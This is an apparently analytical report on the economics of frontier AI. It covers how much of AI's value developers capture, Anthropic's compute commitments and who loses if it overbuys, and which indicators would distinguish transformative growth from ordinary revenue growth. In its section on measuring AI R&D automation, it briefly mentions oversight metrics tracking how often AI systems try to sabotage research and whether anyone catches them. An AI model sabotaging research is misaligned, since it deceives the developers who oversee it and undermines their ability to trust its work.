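The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US economy kept about 2.2% of the value of their new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). On average, they collected about 7% of the gain in the first year, and their profits then fell by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors caught up.

The 2.2% figure counts only profit above the normal return on investment, so an industry could recover all its costs and pay its investors an ordinary return while keeping only that share of the gain. The estimate is also an average across very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large fraction of the gain, while weather forecasters keep little of the value of better forecasts.

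Nordhaus used the estimate to explain the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Shares in computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion in five years, which would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. At the historical rate, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

AI developers could capture an even smaller share of the value they create than the average innovator, because information costs much less to copy than to produce. Their customers switch easily, and distillation gives competitors a shortcut that most industries don't have. A leading model currently keeps its advantage for a few months, while a patent can protect a drug for years.

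However, a competitor can't run a copied model without chips, and training a frontier model costs far more than most inventions. Increasing returns favor the largest developers. A developer can also keep its best model to itself and use it to build a better one, unlike most innovators, whose products don't help them invent the next one. It seems reasonable to expect developers to keep more than 2%, but a share near the 90% of the 1990s would require a long lead with no close competitor.

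### When the funders get their money back

A single outlay of $5 trillion would buy about 100 gigawatts of data centers. With chips that last five years and a 10% return, the payback formula gives a charge of about $1.06 trillion a year. The table shows what is left after that charge if AI adds 3%, 10% or 50% to world output of about $110 trillion. The funders' share is what they collect after running costs but before repaying the outlay.

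| Funders' share of the gain | $3.3 trillion gain a year | $11 trillion gain a year | $55 trillion gain a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −$1.0 trillion | −$0.8 trillion | About zero |
| 10% | −$0.7 trillion | About zero | +$4.4 trillion |
| 25% | −$0.2 trillion | +$1.7 trillion | +$12.7 trillion |
| 50% | +$0.6 trillion | +$4.4 trillion | +$26.4 trillion |

The 2% row assumes innovators collect less than Nordhaus estimated, because its 2% includes the normal return. Innovators who earned the normal return plus 2.2% of an $11 trillion gain would collect about 12% of that gain.

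A transformative gain would make repayment much easier. If the world economy grew 10% a year instead of 2.5%, it would be about $8 trillion larger after one year and $53 trillion larger after five. The funders would need to collect only about 4% of those gains to cover the charges over the chips' life.

But growth like that would probably take much more than one outlay. If companies invested $25 trillion every year, as GATE's planner does in its first year, and bought the same mix of assets, the charges would reach about $26 trillion by the fifth year. The funders would then need half of the gain. Investment on that scale could be well worth it for society and still earn investors a terrible return.

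Short leads can be enough for the industry as a whole to cover the charge on the $5 trillion. If the leading developer collects 25% of an $11 trillion gain and the others collect nothing, some developer has to be in the lead for about five months of every year. But the leader may change from year to year, and each company has its own investors to repay. Staying ahead also costs money. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, which spent all its revenue from the invention on keeping its lead and needed a rescue by 1980.

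A transformative gain would most likely repay its funders if automated research lengthened the leading developer's advantage from months to years, and if that developer had contracted for enough chips before their price rose. If several developers automated research at about the same time, chip owners and suppliers would collect much of the gain while chips were scarce, and customers would collect most of it once chips were plentiful. A competitor that copied the leader's methods could profit at prices too low to cover the leader's research costs.

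Hyperscalers have some protection because they own both chips and shares in developers, so they could profit from either a chip shortage or a dominant developer. They would do badly if good models and chips both became plentiful, though that might be the best outcome for everyone else.

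## How do companies decide how much compute to buy, and who loses if they buy too much?

A developer that automates research needs chips to run the resulting AI, and it must arrange them long before it knows whether the research will succeed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. Once the capacity is ready, the developer owes the rent whether or not customers want it.

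### Wrong by a year

Amodei used Anthropic's growth to explain the danger of buying too much compute. The company's annualized revenue had been rising about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A developer that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows what would happen if revenue fell short of that trend.

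| Path of revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold growth each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly slower growth | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion in revenue, nothing could save the buyer from bankruptcy. That may be a little too strong, since OpenAI survived a 2025 operating loss larger than its revenue because investors kept funding it. But investors would struggle to cover a gap of $200 billion a year. For comparison, Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had raised about $118 billion before fees from its stock market listing and a simultaneous sale of shares to suppliers.

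The trend held for most of 2026 and then weakened. Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $80 billion at the end of October, after growing 23% in three months. At that rate, it would reach about $210 billion at the end of 2027. If a developer with that revenue had committed in February to buying $1 trillion of compute a year, it would owe almost five times its revenue.

A company can be confident in the technology and still buy too much compute. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center", AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any work a person does on a computer, within about one to three years. Amodei is less sure how soon afterward trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and allows for one to five years. An AI system might invent a drug in a week, for example, but a company would still have to test it, get approval and manufacture it.

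### The case for buying more

Patel thought Amodei's caution did not fit well with these forecasts. Human wages are around $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do the work of geniuses would be worth trillions even if it did only part of the work people are paid for. If established companies were slow to use it, it could start its own companies, or the developer could use it for AI research. Even on Amodei's slowest timeline, Patel argued, a developer should want about $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

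Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much compute by 2027, and that the industry as a whole was already on the path Patel described. He roughly estimated that it was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would lead to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. His growth rate is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and the power they need should grow more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt.

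Amodei and Patel also disagreed about how much a single developer gains from extra compute. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would achieve substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. So the case for buying more depends on the value of compute that no customer is paying for, and on whether the developer can survive long enough to benefit.

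### How many units to order

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will buy one. Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 and earns 2 if a customer uses it. Ordering one more unit gains 1 if demand is high enough and loses 1 if it isn't. The unit is worth ordering as long as customers are more likely than not to need it, so the buyer should order enough to meet the median demand forecast.

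Now suppose the developer can use an idle unit for research worth 0.6. An unsold unit then loses only 0.4, so the buyer can accept a higher chance that it goes unsold. In general,

percentile of demand to cover = (price − cost) ÷ (price − value when idle)

With these numbers, that is 1 ÷ 1.4, or the 71st percentile. The table uses a forecast with a median of 100 units and about a two-thirds chance that demand falls between 50 and 200.

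| Value of an idle unit | Percentile of demand to cover | Units to order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50th | 100 |
| 0.3 | 59th | 117 |
| 0.6 | 71st | 148 |
| 0.9 | 91st | 252 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Patel's argument is the case in the last row. If a chip running an AI genius is worth more than it costs even without customers, a company has no reason to stop buying chips.

A developer that believes in capability returns therefore orders 148 instead of 100, even though it expects the same sales. If the belief is correct, the larger order raises average profit from 73 to 80, counting the value of the research. If idle compute is worth nothing, the larger order lowers average profit from 62 to 51. The developer places the same order in both cases, so heavy spending is evidence of what its managers expect but only weak evidence of whether they are right.

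The value of idle compute probably falls as more of it sits idle. Amodei argued that research has strongly diminishing returns, and that raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large. Diminishing returns would bring the best order below 148 units. Being able to rent extra capacity at short notice also favors a smaller order. If late rentals cost 1.5 per unit instead of 1, running short loses only 0.5 per unit, and a buyer with no use for idle chips should cover demand only up to the 33rd percentile. Anthropic relied on such rentals in the third quarter of 2026, though they may not be available when every developer is short of chips.

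A developer's cash also limits its compute purchases as much as its beliefs do, because it can't pay its bills with research progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. In the example, the 10th percentile is 41 units of demand, which would bring in revenue of 82. A buyer with no savings could then afford at most 82 units, however valuable it thought idle compute was. It would need savings of 66 to order 148 units and survive that scenario.

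### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic reported purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion on November 2, 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It raised the total to $900.9 billion eight days later. EconoTimes gives the updated schedule:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
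| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The heaviest payments come between late 2027 and 2030. To keep its third-quarter 2026 ratio of revenue to compute costs, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year during that period, two and a half times its October run rate.

Anthropic may be able to avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, or about 24%, is for agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as the supplier finding the money or getting regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first twelve months. Many of the conditions depend on the supplier, so Anthropic can't simply cancel the full $213.8 billion if sales disappoint. The total also leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay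 under contracts without a fixed value.

Anthropic's firmest obligations are to the big cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at about $276 billion, with roughly $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so payments are delayed if a data center is late.

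Anthropic's customers have made few promises of this kind. They have contracted to pay it $13.8 billion in the future, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the twelve months from October 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Such contracts would narrow the gap.

For now, Anthropic has a large cash buffer of almost $250 billion, made up of the $131 billion it had in October and the $118 billion from its share sales. If revenue levelled off at $80 billion a year, Anthropic bought no compute beyond its commitments, and its other cash costs stayed near $18 billion a year, it would still have around $60 billion at the end of 2030. If revenue fell to $40 billion, the money would run out late in 2029. These rough figures leave out the additional $150–175 billion, but they suggest that slower growth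 alone wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic soon. A fall in revenue or another round of large compute orders would be much more dangerous.

Anthropic may hope to keep its models ahead by automating its research, but it expects to pay its compute suppliers with money from customers and investors. Mowshowitz summarizes its October filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it fails to do this. The passages that Rijo and Kahn quote from the filing support a narrower reading. Anthropic warned investors that its models may soon speed up AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, which is a forecast rather than a business aim. It wrote that to pay for its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

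### Who takes the loss

If Anthropic bought too much compute, its shareholders would lose first, because the company would have spent their cash on machines it didn't need. Investors bought $91.6 billion of new shares from Anthropic in the November listing. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC bought another $26 billion. All seven sell chips or computing, or supply companies that do, so a collapse at Anthropic would reduce their future sales as well as the value of their investments.

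Lenders are next to lose money, although suppliers have taken on part of their risk. A company that exists only to own chips has bought Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that the company owes about $35 billion and that Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier plan, from before the deal closed, for about $31 billion of senior notes, with Broadcom covering some of the loss if the chips resold for too little, and $4.5 billion of junior notes without that support. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips had lost most of their value, the junior lenders would probably lose their money and Broadcom would have to pay much of what the senior lenders were owed.

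Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic the rent on another chip lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of $1.56 billion at the lower rate or $1.90 billion at the higher one. The arrangement saves Anthropic cash while it is growing, but Broadcom loses more if the growth stops.

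Google, one of Anthropic's main backers, can make $30 billion of its promised investment depend on revenue targets. If sales are weak, Anthropic could lose funding just when it needs it.

Landlords' losses depend on their contracts. The data center company TeraWulf has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. If chips last five years, someone has to fill the site with new equipment about four times during the lease. If Anthropic failed, TeraWulf would still have a building with a power connection, but it might have to accept a lower rent. SpaceX carries more of the risk from the start. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with ninety days' notice. Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion during the notice period, and SpaceX would have to find another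 customer for the chips.

Cloud companies face a similar problem on a larger scale, since Anthropic may not be able to pay the $276 billion it has promised them. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also need outside financing to buy chips and build data centers, and if lenders pull back, Anthropic could lose capacity that its customers want.

### Railways and fiber

Investors have lost heavily on useful infrastructure before. Britain's Parliament approved thousands of miles of new railway in 1845 and 1846. Many investors paid only a deposit on their shares and promised to pay the rest as construction progressed, much as developers now commit to pay for data centers on delivery. Railway share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, while the companies were calling in that money. The railway network more than doubled in length over the same years, and it benefited passengers and freight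 companies for generations.

Telecommunications companies made a forecasting error like the one Amodei fears. In the late 1990s, many repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow to about 160 times its original level at the claimed rate, compared with four times at the true rate. Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, while better equipment let each fiber carry more data. Global Crossing, whose shares had been worth more than $40 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a new owner bought a majority stake for $250 million. Internet use kept growing throughout, partly because the glut made capacity cheap.

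Both cases show that falling share prices would be poor evidence against AI as a technology. But an AI bust might leave less of value behind. Railway lines and fiber can last for decades, so later owners had time to find uses for them, while AI chips may be worth running for only about five years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but chips are most of the cost.

### If the funding stopped

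Weak sales alone could at first leave more compute for research. Amodei described a hypothetical developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, earning $150 billion in revenue. If customers needed only $30 billion of that compute, revenue would drop to $90 billion. The developer could use the other $70 billion of compute for research, but it would lose $10 billion before counting its other costs.

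The developer could continue only while someone covered the loss. If investors refused, canceling experiments wouldn't save much, because the developer would still owe rent on its chips. It would have to rent them to someone else, renegotiate its contracts or go bankrupt. As Amodei pointed out, developers also can't devote all their compute to research, because without revenue they couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute.

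The existing chips would keep running as long as they earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost, but their users would change. Google could keep funding its research from advertising profits, while a developer that depends on outside investors would have to give up capacity. Lower rents would help any developer that still had cash.

A loss of funding would affect new purchases most. If chip sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, the stock of computing would grow 60% in the next year and 38% in the year after, ignoring retired chips, instead of 150% each year. Software progress would also slow if AI research is limited by the computing available for experiments. A developer whose AI could already do most of the research might still reach a capability return with the chips it had, but others would have to wait for funding to recover.

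## Which observations would tell a transformative gain from ordinary revenue growth?

A developer's revenue and chip orders can look the same whether or not it is about to automate its research, so an observer needs evidence that would be much more likely in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation in one case by its probability in the other.

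### How far one observation should move an opinion

The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor gives a transformative gain a 20% chance and ordinary revenue growth 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the investor then observes something three times as likely under transformation as under ordinary growth, the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability of transformation rises to 43%. If the observation is only 1.1 times as likely, the odds become 1.1 to 4 and the probability rises to 22%. The investor would need about twelve separate observations of the weaker kind to learn as much as from one of the stronger kind.

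The absence of faster AI research would be stronger evidence than its presence, because transformation through automated research almost requires faster research. Suppose the probability of a transformative gain is initially 20%. Suppose also that faster research has a 90% chance of appearing if such a gain is on the way, and a 40% chance under ordinary growth, since AI can speed up research for a while without transforming the economy. Finding faster research multiplies the odds of a transformative gain by 2.25 and raises its probability to 36%. Not finding it divides the odds by six and lowers the probability to 4%.

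People often mistake evidence against a shortfall, the third possible outcome, for evidence of transformation. For example, an investor starts with probabilities of 20% for transformation, 50% for ordinary growth and 30% for a shortfall. AI revenue then doubles in a year, which had an 80%, 70% and 20% chance of happening under those outcomes, respectively. The new probabilities are 28%, 61% and 11%. Transformation has gained eight points, but mostly because a shortfall now looks unlikely. The odds of transformation relative to ordinary growth have risen only from 0.40 to 0.46.

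### What each outcome predicts

| Indicator | Transformative gain | Ordinary revenue growth | Shortfall | Main confound | Leads or lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue growth | Fast, unless developers use the chips for research instead | Fast, then slower | Slow or negative | Sales shift toward the fastest-growing company | Lags |
| Capex growth | Fast for many years | Fast, then in line with revenue | Fast, then a sharp cut | Optimism, higher chip prices | Leads, but only as a sign of expectations |
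| Share of code written by AI | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | High | More code without more useful work | Leads, then reaches its ceiling |
| Measured research speed-up | Grows with each generation of models | Small, or a single jump | Small or none | New training methods, more compute | Leads |
| Progress per unit of research compute | Level or rising | Falling | Falling | Methods that work best at large scale | Leads |
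| Split of compute between research and customers | Research grows faster, even when customers would pay for the chips | Follows customer demand | Research share may rise as customers leave | Weak sales, more efficient models | Leads |
| Models withheld for internal use | Best models stay inside for longer | Short delays for testing | Short delays, because developers need sales | Safety concerns, scarce chips, fear of copying | Leads |
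| Productivity | Grows several times faster than usual | Grows somewhat faster | Little change | Business cycle, later revisions | Lags |
| Labor's share of income | Falls a long way while output grows quickly | Changes slightly | Little change | Higher profits for other reasons | Lags |
| Real interest rates | Rise a lot | Rise somewhat, as companies borrow for chips | Fall when the boom ends | Government borrowing, central bank policy | Lead, if investors see it coming |

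Productivity here means output per hour of work, and labor's share is the part of national income that goes to wages and benefits. Both would change only after businesses were using AI across much of the economy. A fall in labor's share is less certain than a rise in productivity, because wages could rise quickly as long as people did essential tasks that AI couldn't.

Real interest rates, meaning rates minus expected inflation, should rise before transformative growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect very profitable projects want to borrow more. This happens only if investors expect the growth, so unchanged rates might only mean that they don't.

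### Why the best-known indicators are weak

Revenue, capex and AI-written code get the most attention, and both hypotheses predict that all three will rise.

Total revenue growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the industry's growth rate rises as its fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one developer earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

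Capex, as in the newsvendor example, mainly reveals what managers expect.

The share of code written by AI is closer to the research, but it can't exceed 100%, and a company that sells an ordinary coding tool would probably reach a high share too. The volume of code can keep growing, but it measures research poorly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic wrote that the growth in its engineers' code output was "almost certainly an overstatement" of their gain in productivity.

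Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't speed up. Even if coding took no time, they would finish projects at most twice as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that with a strict bottleneck like this, faster coding can also increase the amount of code only up to a fixed limit. If code output rises far beyond that limit, the extra code may be replacing some of the other work, for instance by letting people test many ideas instead of choosing carefully among a few, or it may be worth less than the code people wrote before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions, and the amount of code alone can't show which explanation is right.

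### Better evidence from inside developers

A direct measurement of research speed has to show both that progress accelerated and that AI caused it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked about each separately in its assessment of Anthropic.

The cause of faster progress is harder to establish, because a good idea can nearly double the pace with hardly any of the research automated. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) were spreading. AI was doing very little of the research then. Even in early 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic put into use, according to The Decoder.

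Chan and Huamani also describe two ways METR's method could exaggerate an acceleration. The method relies on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The latest gains would also look too large if the company had understated its earlier progress.

Progress per unit of research compute helps distinguish better research from a larger budget. If a developer triples both its algorithms' efficiency and its research compute every year, each chip contributes a third as much progress as the year before, which is the normal pattern when ideas get harder to find. If AI researchers kept efficiency tripling every year on the same chips, progress per chip would stay level, which would be much better evidence of a capability return.

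Algorithms that help most at large scale can distort this measure too, so Davidson wants companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's training scale. The choice of test also matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It allows comparisons over several years, but it misses any gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as coding and are rewarded for success.

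The useful compute split is between the developer's own use of its models and its customers' use. If internal use grows from 10 units to 30 while customers' use grows from 90 to 270, both have tripled and nothing suggests more automation. If internal use instead grows to 90 and customers' use to 210, the internal share rises from 10% to 30%. This is good evidence of a capability return only if customers would have paid for the extra chips, because a developer with weak sales has idle chips to use for research anyway.

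Withheld models are an indicator, but they also distort other indicators, because anyone who tracks only released models misses the progress a developer keeps to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only once the chart includes internal models. But the chart must also include internal models from earlier periods. If it shows older models at their release dates and recent ones months before release, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in dating.

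### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when each observation adds new evidence. Suppose rising revenue, rising capex and more AI-written code each have a ratio of 1.5 in favor of a transformative gain. Multiplying them gives 3.4, which would raise a 20% probability of such a gain to 46%. But better coding models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for chips. If, given the rise in revenue, capex and AI-written code would have risen just as much under either hypothesis, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the probability rises only to 27%.

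An additional indicator supports transformation to the extent that, given everything already observed, it is more likely under transformation than under ordinary revenue growth. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between similar indicators. A research speed-up at one developer and a rise in national productivity come from different data and have different confounds. A speed-up and a rise in progress per unit of compute at the same developer may both reflect the same new model, and ten news articles about one METR study count as a single observation.

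### Discounting a company's report about itself

Suppose an accurate measurement would show a large research speed-up 90% of the time under transformation and 30% of the time under ordinary growth, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that when the measurement shows no large speed-up, the company still reports one half the time, because it picks flattering data or asks leading questions. The company then reports a large speed-up 95% of the time under transformation and 65% of the time under ordinary growth, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

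The errors can be unintentional. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were imprecise. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A developer might overstate its progress when raising money or understate it when worried about regulation. Chan and Huamani report that METR, after seeing private data, thought Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 understated the acceleration. A reader should therefore treat a company's claim as weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, rather than assume that the true number is lower.

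Outside review helps, but readers still have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A more basic problem, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove wrong.

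### Proposals for measuring automated research

The most detailed proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which lists fourteen metrics. The table covers the ten most directly related to how much research AI is doing or how fast it is progressing.

| Metric | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's scores on research tasks | Companies, outside testers | Tests are tidier than real research |
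| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Companies, outside researchers | Expensive, and depends on the people's skill |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Companies, outside estimates | Doesn't identify the cause of the gain |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, using surveys outsiders design | Subjective |
| AI's role in major decisions | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Subjective, and reveals strategy |
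| How researchers spend their time | Companies, using tracking software | Priorities can change for other reasons |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, outsiders using public profiles | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human tasks |
| How developers divide compute | Companies, governments, outside estimates | Companies may use different categories |
| Compute's share of research spending | Companies, governments | Also rises with chip prices or larger training runs |
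| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from written rules |

The other four metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether anyone catches them.

Compute's share of research spending is one of the easiest metrics to calculate, but it can mislead. In Jones's model, the share rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when they get better at the tasks they already do, so a falling share could accompany faster research.

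Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened and that outsiders would struggle to verify them. Compute may be easier to verify because invoices and electricity bills record spending on chips and power, whereas the share of research that AI "leads" depends on someone's judgment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, along with how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs". Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to much of its internal data.

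Policy groups want some of this information to be public. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that companies share data on research automation and that Congress require them to be transparent about how they manage its risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies disclose both what AI can automate in tests and how much of their own work they have automated. Both measures are useful because a company may be slow to use abilities its models already have.

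There is no agreed value at which any of these metrics should change people's minds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't proposed levels at which its measurements would trigger limits. Companies' safety policies contain thresholds, such as making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year, but deciding whether a company has crossed one takes judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low.

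### What would count against each outcome

People can agree on how much research AI does and still disagree about what it implies. Some see a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. After a July 2025 workshop on the subject, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that more data might not resolve the disagreement, though better indicators would still be valuable. Setting likelihood ratios before looking at the evidence at least makes it harder to reinterpret every result as support for a favorite view.

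The ratios below are rough judgments of how likely each observation is under transformation compared with ordinary growth. A ratio above 1 favors transformation, and a ratio below 1 favors ordinary growth.

| Result | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue, capex or AI-written code keeps rising | About 1.1 |
| AI progress at a developer roughly doubles in speed once, and outsiders think AI is the main cause | 2 |
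| It speeds up again over two more generations of models, without faster growth in research compute | 5 |
| Software efficiency keeps growing at its usual rate for two years on the same amount of research compute | 4 |
| Developers turn away well-paying customers to run more AI researchers | 2 |
| Productivity grows more than 5% a year for three years, not counting recovery from a recession | 10 or more |
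| AI does most research tasks for two years, but progress is no faster than before | 1/6 |
| Progress per unit of research compute keeps falling as fast as it did before AI agents | 1/3 |
| Developers' own share of AI use stays flat while their models get much better at research | 1/2 |
| Productivity growth stays normal for two years | Slightly below 1 |
| Productivity growth stays normal for ten years after AI takes over most research | 1/10 or less |

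The single doubling gets a ratio of only 2 because AI could cause it and then run into a bottleneck, which would leave the economy growing at its usual pace. Several of these results would come from the same developer's data, so multiplying their ratios would count some evidence twice.

Which results count against transformation depends on what limits research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing research directions, still limited overall progress. Progress would then look ordinary until AI took over that activity, and the metrics might barely show the change before research sped up. If researchers can identify such a bottleneck and AI is improving at it quickly, the 1/6 assigned to two years without faster progress should be closer to 1/2.

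## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Since the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more data about how their researchers use AI. Counts of activity, such as lines of code, are the weakest evidence of whether research has sped up. Researchers' own estimates are better, controlled tests are better still, and measurements of how quickly models improve are the best of the four.

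### More code, and more work led by AI

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's October filing for the figure in its title.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times the 2024 number in the third quarter. If the two figures use the same method, the number of lines merged per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Most of the new code therefore probably contributes much less to the business and the research than the old code did.

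AI does some work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had never thought the errors worth that much of anyone's time, so the fixes must have been worth less to it than four years of salary.

The share of research and development that Claude leads is a more direct measure of automation. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

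A share like this can rise without people handing over any of their work. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and Claude then takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If every task counts equally, Claude leads 26% of the 135 tasks, while people still lead 100. The rise since February is still impressive, provided the models judged consistently. Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A judge biased toward Claude models would inflate both results.

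OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028. It expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

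A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), compares the use of agents with what the company pays its staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher's use would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently expects a lot from these agents, but its spending on them, like capex, is weaker evidence of results.

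### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the extra low-value work that inflates counts of code written. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

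People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut their time by 20%.

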